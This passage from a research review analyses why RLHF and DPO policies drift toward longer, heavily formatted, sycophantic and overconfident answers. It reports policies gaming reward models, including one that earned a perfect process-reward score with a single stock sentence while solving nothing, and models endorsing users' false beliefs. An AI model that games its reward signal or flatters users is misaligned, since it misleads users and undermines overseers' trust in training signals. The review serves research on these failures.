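*ODIN* (2024) reports a wider search over optimizer settings. It compares policies by the score they reach at each length, so a method gets no credit just for producing longer responses. A larger KL weight prevented the most extreme growth in length, but it kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered its scores. Tighter limits on each PPO update helped by about 2.5 points. Capping the reward helped only with careful tuning. The search produced no simple rule for choosing the settings.

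The paper's own method changes the reward model. It gives the model two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, whose sum has to predict the raters' choices. Besides the usual preference loss, training minimizes

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r^L, \mathrm{len})$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. This pushes the credit for length into $r^L$, which reinforcement learning then ignores. Policies trained on $r^Q$ alone scored better at a given length than those trained with an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. That is good evidence that the reward model was a large part of the problem, since the optimizer stayed the same.

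The reward model may have learned to reward length because longer answers won more often in its training data. Singhal and colleagues tested this by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT also fell to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. Length no longer predicted the labels there, so the reward model was probably rewarding something else that longer answers tend to have. Under the covariance rule, this correlation is enough to make answers longer.

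Another change to the data left the balance of lengths alone and added pairs in which an answer to the right question was preferred to an answer to a different question. This lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets, with no loss of accuracy. The extra pairs taught the reward model about relevance, and its scores then depended less on length.

### From a weak preference to a strong correlation

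The longer answer is preferred in only 56% to 63% of labeled pairs, yet the correlation between reward and length is 0.55 to 0.72. The reward models appear at first to have greatly amplified the slight preference for length in their training labels.

Some of the difference arises because a correlation ignores scale. Suppose a reward model has learned from WebGPT only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. It scores the longer answer 0.23 higher, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula predicts 55.7%. Its scores don't overstate how often longer answers win, even though they depend only on length.

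A rough calculation shows how much correlation to expect from a reward model that has learned other things too. Suppose that the differences in length, the differences in score and the noise in the labels are all normally distributed. Let $h$ be the share of pairs in which the longer answer won, and $a$ the reward model's accuracy. If the model gives length exactly the weight that the labels justify, its correlation with length should be

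$$\rho = \frac{\sin\big(\pi(h - \tfrac12)\big)}{\sin\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)}$$

This comes to about 0.5 on all three datasets. We would therefore expect a correlation of about 0.5 from a reward model that predicts preferences this poorly, even if it did not overvalue length. The measured correlation is only slightly higher on Stack (0.55), but the gap is larger on RLCD (0.67) and WebGPT (0.72). The reward models for those two datasets may overvalue length, or the generated answers used to measure the correlation may differ from the labelled ones.

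Even a reward model that weights length accurately can produce a large drift. The first-order formula multiplies the covariance by $1/\beta$, and developers often rescale rewards or adjust $\beta$ until training makes progress. Either change can turn a small reward advantage for longer answers into a strong incentive.

Singhal and colleagues also tracked how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in each training pair, over five passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the margin was large in either direction, the higher-scored answer was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred answer. The mistakes occurred on pairs used for training, so a lack of similar data cannot explain them. Model size was not the main obstacle either, since a 13-billion-parameter version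 was only slightly more accurate.

### Length growth under DPO

DPO also lengthens answers. In Singhal and colleagues' own DPO runs, average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute this growth to answers outside the training distribution. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and on the Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The trained policies' answers were about twice as long on average, and they grew longer as $\beta$ fell.

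Park and colleagues then computed DPO's implicit reward on the labelled answers, where it had little or no relation to length, and on the policy's own answers, where length explained 30% to 46% of its variance. They concluded that the policy exploits errors that appear only outside the labelled data. Sparse data would then explain what had looked like the clearest case of systematic bias.

The comparison has a flaw, however. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

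$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

When the trained policy writes the answer, the expected value of each term in the implicit reward, given the text so far, is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers have more of these terms, so they tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the policy learned nothing about length. On labelled answers, the expected value of a term can be positive or negative. Some of the contrast between the two sets of answers would therefore appear under any policy that differs from its reference.

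A response of twice the average length is more unusual among summaries than among dialogue answers. Labelled summaries have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, so one of twice the average length is rare in the data, at nearly three standard deviations above the mean. Dialogue answers have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, and one of twice the average length is only about one standard deviation above the mean.

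An explicit reward model does not have the summation problem, but its scores can still depend on length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained one on the Anthropic dialogues and tested it on held-out pairs from the same source. It agreed with raters about 80% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, and 59% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. This shows a length bias even on answers similar to its training data.

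It is less clear whether the reward model overvalues length. Raters chose the longer answer in 58% of these pairs and the shorter in 40%; the rest were tied in length. An ideal predictor would combine these two percentages correctly with other, normally distributed evidence. With the same overall accuracy as the reward model, it would be right about 81% of the time when raters chose the longer answer and 56% when they chose the shorter. The reward model's two accuracies were slightly closer together, so on these pairs it seems to have reproduced the raters' tendency to choose longer answers without adding to it.

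Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve to reward as a function of length. Reward rose most steeply, and almost in a straight line, up to 100 tokens, then more slowly up to 200, with no clear trend beyond that. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report that it sometimes dips slightly for the longest answers. This suggests that the problem is not reward models extending "longer is better" to lengths they have rarely seen, because the curve should then keep climbing at those lengths. But these are dataset answers, and a policy under optimization might find long answers unlike any in the test set.

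*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a third cause, the length sensitivity of DPO's own optimization. A loss that reduces this sensitivity made outputs 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance. The sensitivity could explain part of the length growth under DPO, but growth under PPO with a separate reward model must have other causes.

The evidence on length favors systematic bias as the starting point, since reward models already reward length on familiar answers. The strongest evidence for extrapolation comes from Park and colleagues' summaries, where the policy clearly exceeded the lengths that raters had compared.

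### When longer answers are better

Longer answers may deserve their higher scores, since people often want more detail and some prompts ask for it. In one example from Singhal et al., preferring the longer answer is not bias, because it makes the right choice. The prompt asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The reference policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but added a long and partly wrong explanation.

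In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) treat a preference for a longer answer as length bias only if its content is no better. They rewrite an answer at other lengths while keeping its meaning, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. If more than half of the comparisons with these rewrites reverse the reward model's choice, they attribute that choice to length. The method depends on deciding when two texts have the same content, which is easy for filler but harder for an added example or a restated conclusion that only some readers find helpful.

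A more direct test is whether a policy can do as well without the extra length. On Stack, the policy that Singhal and colleagues trained with the balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than even the reference policy, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO policy's 257-token answers. On the dialogues, Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss. After two passes through the data, their policy had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO with answers almost half as long. Ordinary DPO had nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass, and its win rate never improved after that. GPT-4 judged these dialogue comparisons and tends to favor longer answers, which makes the result for the shorter ones more convincing.

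WebGPT provides no such result because its balanced reward model learned almost nothing. The 98% of WebGPT's reward gain that came with longer answers may partly reflect real improvements in those answers.

### Length in current reward models

Singhal and colleagues' figures describe small models from 2023, and reward models have changed since. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark. For each of a set of grade-school math questions, they generated a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of similar length (about 171 words), and a padded correct answer (about 477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the concise and padded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

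None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, could hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it favored the correct answer much more often once that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Length penalties in training can also have side effects.

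Overall, reward now depends much less on length. Fein and colleagues had the five reward models score 64 candidate answers to each of several hundred general prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 experiments. The size of the drop is uncertain because the prompts and policies differ, and optimization can still exploit a small correlation.

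Researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) aims to correct for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Length can also grow without a reward model trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes GRPO training that rewarded answers for meeting a list of written criteria. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should include, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

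### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is even easier to change than length, since a policy can put words in bold without adding content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) began by counting formatting in existing preference data. In about 50,000 conversations where users of a public website had voted between two models, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, against 31.7% of losing ones. For bold text, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. GPT-4 preferred formatted answers more strongly. In a set of its judgments, 42.8% of winning answers used bold text, against 16.8% of losing ones. The team concluded that people and GPT-4 both favor lists, bold text and exclamation marks, while only GPT-4 favors emojis and links.

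Better models may simply use more formatting, so these counts do not prove that anyone chose an answer for its lists. For a cleaner test, the researchers took answers with a given kind of formatting, removed it and left everything else unchanged. They made 200 such pairs for each kind. An indifferent judge would favor the formatted version half the time. The results, with ties counted as half a win, include:

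| | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX (standard reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (scores several qualities separately) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Zephyr (implicit reward of a DPO model) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

The biases differ between models and often match the training data. In FsfairX's training data, for example, losing answers had slightly more emojis than winning ones. The team did not show the stripped pairs to people, so its only evidence about human preferences is the counts. In one case, GPT-4 chose a rigorous solution to a trigonometry problem over a plainer one, then reversed its choice when the researchers bolded parts of the plainer solution.

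Very little data is enough to make a reward model favor lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 preference pairs with all bold text and lists filtered out, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Then they added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without it. Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. With bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate at which the model chose the bold version from 57.5% to 88%.

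This setup made the formatting bias unusually easy to learn. In each added pair, the formatting was the only difference that could explain the label, and the filtered data contained no example of a formatted answer losing. The bias would be harder to learn from ordinary preference data. Still, the experiment shows that a dataset can contain a bias that isn't visible in its overall statistics.

The filtered reward model matters for the dispute over causes because its training data contained neither bold text nor lists. Its 57.5% for bold text must therefore come from extrapolation, perhaps from associations in the language model it was built on. The team used this reward model to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained a policy on those pairs with DPO. Both bold text and lists became more common, even though the reward model showed almost no preference between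 answers that differed only in their use of lists. A likely reason is that answers with lists had other features that it rewarded, as with headers and length in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Lists have also become more common under every member of an ensemble of separately trained reward models.

Zhang and colleagues then compared training methods, using a reward model biased toward bold text and lists. Offline DPO sampled all its answers from the initial policy. Iterative DPO split the same 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000 and sampled from the latest policy each time. After one round, its policy used about as much formatting as the offline DPO policy did after all the prompts, and by the end it used considerably more. PPO, which also samples from the current policy, led to more formatting than offline DPO too.

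The team's explanation is that online methods keep finding new ways to exploit the reward model. Two other differences could contribute. Iterative DPO replaced its reference policy after every round, so the KL penalty never measured the policy's total distance from the original model. The PPO run began with a KL weight of 0.01, a tenth of DPO's. Repeated optimization from a moving starting point would amplify a bias even if the policy never produced an unfamiliar kind of answer, as repeated rounds of best-of-N do.

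Removing every pair that contained bold text or a list was impractical because it eliminated 57% of the data, and the resulting reward model did worse on a standard benchmark. Adapting *ODIN*'s two outputs to formatting brought both preferences close to 50% while keeping most of the benchmark performance.

### Style in step-by-step reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They learn which steps are correct or likely to lead to the right result, so raters' preference for long or tidy answers should not affect them. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy could still use style to gain reward from these models.

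In initial tests, rephrasing ordinary solutions or making them wordier without changing the mathematics almost always moved scores from two process reward models by less than 0.1. A small policy was then trained with GRPO on competition problems, with a Skywork process reward model as its only source of reward. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but its share of correct answers never exceeded 4%.

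To see what the policy had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to a second set of problems, keeping the mathematical content. Training had raised the policy's score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. The policy solved so few problems that the remaining 57% cannot reflect much improvement in reasoning either. Tiwari and colleagues describe its solutions as elaborate but flawed.

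The 43% estimate is uncertain because the team did not rephrase the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, so part of the fall could come from rephrasing itself. The initial tests make this less likely, but they used a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, whereas training used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The smaller model may be sensitive to wording in any solution, or only in the kind of solution that optimization produces. The second possibility would resemble Park and colleagues' account of length.

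The second process reward model, from the Qwen family, is designed to find the first wrong step, and the team used its lowest step score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the policy earned a perfect score with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," but solved no problems. Under this reward, the policy drifted toward shorter answers because another step could lower the score but not raise it.

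## Do policies become more agreeable because raters reward agreement?

Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues measure it with an indicator $A(x,y)$, which is 1 if response $y$ endorses the belief in prompt $x$ and 0 if it corrects that belief. A policy's sycophancy is the average of $A$ over prompts that contain a false belief:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big]$$

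Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. This excludes agreement with true beliefs and factual errors on prompts where the user expressed no belief. Other researchers also count flattery, or deferring to the user on matters of taste.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). A user who suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure" lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted its answer and asked "Are you sure?" The developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the raters' choices. If raters are responsible, they must favor agreement even when the user is wrong, the reward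 model must learn that preference, and optimization must make such answers more common.

### What raters choose

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from these features. The regression was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held constant, no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

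But users are often right, and the regression does not distinguish agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) makes this distinction in three datasets. A language model rated each answer's agreement with the user on a seven-point scale and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92% of the time.

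The first dataset is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The second is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. The third is Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries compared answers chosen to reflect diverse values. Each gap below is the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

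| | Anthropic dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chose the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Answers equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
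| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of pairs in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Longer answers won at a rate similar to 59% in Singhal and colleagues' data. Much of the preference for agreement is justified, since a good answer to a correct claim should agree with it. When the user's moral claim is invalid, this preference nearly disappears among raters of the Anthropic dialogues but gets stronger among Chatbot Arena voters.

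For factual misconceptions, the best evidence comes from an experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, then chose between an answer that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 had rated more likely to be true. The workers were judging answers to someone else's question, so wanting to hear their own views confirmed is unlikely to fully explain their choices. Some probably found the false answer persuasive, and others may have already believed the misconception.

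### When biased choices produce a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues worked out what pattern of choices would make a reward model favor agreement. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, directly compare the two kinds of answer. Their mixed-pair bias statistic averages the log-odds of the agreeing answer winning. For the Bradley–Terry model it is

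$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log\frac{P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is drawn from the reference policy's agreeing answers and $y_0$ from its correcting ones. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model is flexible and has unlimited data, then $B$ equals the difference between the two groups' mean rewards. By the covariance rule, its sign gives the direction of the drift on that prompt under weak optimization pressure.

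The statistic can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, so $B$ is about −0.09 and agreement has the lower mean reward. Very weak optimization would make agreement slightly rarer. Once $1/\beta$ passes about 0.1, agreement becomes more common than it was before optimization, because probability shifts from the fawning answers to the agreeing ones that raters like.

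Real reward models do not match raters exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favors agreement on average if

$$B(x) > \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 5 percentage points and $\delta = 0.1$, $B$ has to exceed 0.56. Raters who chose the agreeing answer in every mixed pair about 64% of the time would reach that threshold. A smaller bias may well have the same effect, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

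Balancing a dataset between two sides of a debate would not remove raters' bias toward agreement. Raters can favor responses that agree with a user who thinks a public policy works and also responses that agree with a user who thinks it fails, and the reward model then learns to reward agreement in both cases.

Raters might choose a false answer because it seems more supportive, or because they hold the false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters more when people label answers to their own prompts, since someone who writes a misconception into a question probably believes it. They call this author-coupled labelling and expect it to produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by other people, but they did not test this.

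Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures offer some support for the idea that raters favor agreement more when they wrote the prompts themselves. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, had by far the largest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. On contested factual claims, though, the gap was slightly larger in the Anthropic dialogues (9.8 points) than in Chatbot Arena (7.8). The datasets also differ in their instructions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers, any of which could explain the contrast. A proper test would have the people who wrote the prompts and a separate group label the same pairs.

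### What reward models score higher

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which learned helpfulness from human judgments and harmlessness from AI judgments. The model scored an answer endorsing a user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. That result is weak evidence that the model rewarded agreement, because the sycophantic answer also gave supporting arguments, while the correction gave none. The sycophantic answer usually scored lower than a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

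Even the 45% may be high for ordinary answers, because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 samples using a related reward model's scores, and they report no such selection for the corrections. But mistakes also appeared in another test on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each prompt, and had different judges pick the best. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would still have picked a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because some sets of samples contained no truthful answer. The Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, so it passed over a truthful one on roughly half of these misconceptions.

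Shapira and colleagues looked for the same tendency in three public reward models that had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. They took trivia questions and common misconceptions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then compared the two groups' mean scores.

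The three reward models favored correction on most prompts, but agreement had the higher mean reward on about 30% to 40% of them. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer. It was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no better.

Shapira and colleagues used two system prompts to get 64 answers of each kind. One instructed the model to support the user's view and never acknowledge that it could be wrong, and the other instructed it to put accuracy first. The answers could therefore differ in tone, confidence and length as well as in agreement, and the team did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Answers that agree without being instructed to might also score differently. Some of the test prompts also don't involve a misconception. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue, and in one template the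 user suggests the correct answer. If these count toward the total, the share for real misconceptions could be different.

### Wrong labels or missing data?

When raters choose a false answer to an ordinary question, the preference data already covers that question, and more labels from the same raters would only repeat the mistake. Shapira and colleagues formalize this in their result on $B$, where the reward favors agreement even with unlimited data. Neither sparse data nor a reward model that overvalues agreement relative to its raters is needed to explain that preference. The error can lie in the labels themselves, as it did with the robot hand that fooled its raters.

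Missing data could still add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to favour agreement in general, even if raters had good reasons to prefer it in those cases. The model may then favour agreement with false claims too, even when its raters would have chosen the correction. More comparisons on prompts with false claims would help in that case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed labels without training reward models on them, so they could not measure how often this happens.

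A result from Sharma and colleagues suggests that the Claude 2 reward model had learned something about which answers were true, but gave this too little weight when the user had not asked for truthful answers. They added a short exchange to the start of each dialogue, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. The reward model then selected more truthful answers, although its parameters had not changed.

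### Does optimization increase sycophancy?

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on the three behaviors Sharma and colleagues tracked. Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user claims to like it. It concerns the user's tastes and may involve no false belief. Answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion, and mimicry is repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

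The team first applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer sycophancy and mimicry both fell as N rose to 32. But mimicry rose, as did feedback sycophancy, during the reinforcement learning that used the same reward model to produce Claude 2.

The covariance rule allows for this. If one policy's corrections are clear and well explained, and another's are curt, the same reward model can score correction higher than agreement for the first policy and lower for the second. The reinforcement learning run also used its own mix of prompts, and a habit learned on some of them could spread to questions about poems. Sharma and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. They did find sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or imitation of human-written answers must account for some of it.

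Shapira and colleagues divided their prompts by whether agreeing answers had a higher mean reward than the others, then applied best-of-N sampling to a different policy with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest. Some such pattern was bound to appear, since best-of-N picks the answer the reward model scores highest. But the experiment also showed that the scores of answers one model had been instructed to write predicted whether another model's own answers would become more or less sycophantic.

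No one has run the same test with reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues found that a publicly released version of the policy, trained further with PPO, was more sycophantic than the original. But they compared the two on all prompts together, so the result does not show whether sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored it. The overall rise is a little surprising, because their reward models favored correction on most prompts. They did not train the PPO version themselves, however, and a different reward signal could explain the rise.

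### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

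In its second account, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and added that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

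The explanation fits the covariance rule. If training adds two reward signals together with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the drift in agreement under weak pressure is approximately

$$\Delta_A \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\big[w_1\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A,r_1) + w_2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(A,r_2)\big]$$

A primary reward signal that covaries negatively with agreement can keep agreement low until a second signal that covaries positively with it gets enough weight. With thumbs-up ratings, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

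OpenAI's pre-release tests did not stop the update. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and based its decision on the users' response. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new signal rewarded.

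OpenAI has since reported less sycophancy in GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early data from real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Rates still vary by subject. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

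### Agreement without human raters

In a later release, sycophancy rose along with users' approval. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to its predecessor in about 65% of blind comparisons on live traffic. On a sycophancy test from Sharma and colleagues, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 7% for Grok 4, 19% for Grok 4.1 when it reasons before answering, and 23% when it does not. The rate rose even though xAI had also trained the new model to be less sycophantic.

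Human raters may not have caused that rise. xAI used other AI models as reward models to improve Grok's style and personality, alongside human feedback, and it has not published how much each contributed. Users may also have preferred Grok 4.1 for reasons unrelated to agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that AI judges can introduce a preference for agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, once with instructions that emphasized a value and once with instructions that emphasized its opposite.

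After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was higher with the emphasized version for all 20 values. The average difference was small (39.9% against 36.9%), but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

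Agreement also depends on what an assistant knows about the user. In one experiment, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models' weights were the same with and without the profile, but earlier preference training may have taught them to respond to profiles this way.

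## Does preference tuning make models hedge more or less?

"Hedging" covers at least three behaviors. If someone asks whether grapefruit interferes with their blood-pressure tablets, a model can state uncertainty ("I'm not sure, but I think it does"), give a caveat or refusal ("I can't give medical advice"), or use vague, noncommittal wording ("some experts suggest diet may play a role"). Preference tuning tends to make statements of uncertainty rarer. Refusals became more common when raters rewarded harmlessness. In one set of experiments, vague wording increased while admissions of ignorance nearly disappeared.

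### Stating uncertainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I think it's", and phrases that strengthen it, such as "I'm certain it's". They gave multiple-choice questions to three GPT-3 models, with prompts that mostly asked for some expression of certainty. The base model and the model with supervised training used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the model trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but its chat models had gone through both supervised training and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

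Losing the weakeners matters because people treat plain statements as confident. When 25 participants had to choose between relying on an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and looking it up, they relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with a weakener.

To find the cause, the team examined four preference datasets and a DeBERTa reward model trained on them. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.2 at most. The reward model's gap was far larger. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. That gap of 5.9 would correspond to raters choosing the plain answer 99.7% of the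 time.

Reward learning seems to have turned a slight dislike of hedging into a severe one, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because a hedge is a small part of a long answer but most of a one-line answer about a capital. The reward model also gave strengthened answers only 0.82, so part of the penalty may apply to any unnecessary preface, not only to hedges.

The preference against hedging may also be partly justified. People who hedge are often less likely to be correct, so a rater who prefers the better answer will reject more hedges. But Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence that some of this preference is a mistake. They used hidden instructions to make models answer assertively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark errors, and checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive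 answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

In the same study, assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that better answers may simply sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but those models differ in many ways besides RLHF.

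Newer reward models penalize hedging more heavily. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions from four benchmarks. An ideal reward model would score a wrong answer higher with this preface than without it. The first two columns below show how often each model did so on two of the benchmarks. The last column shows the drop, averaged over all four, in how often each model scored the correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

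| Reward model | Chose hedged wrong answer, math | Chose hedged wrong answer, PlausibleQA | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 31.2% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 6.0% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 23.9% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 62.6% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 8.3% | 27.1 |

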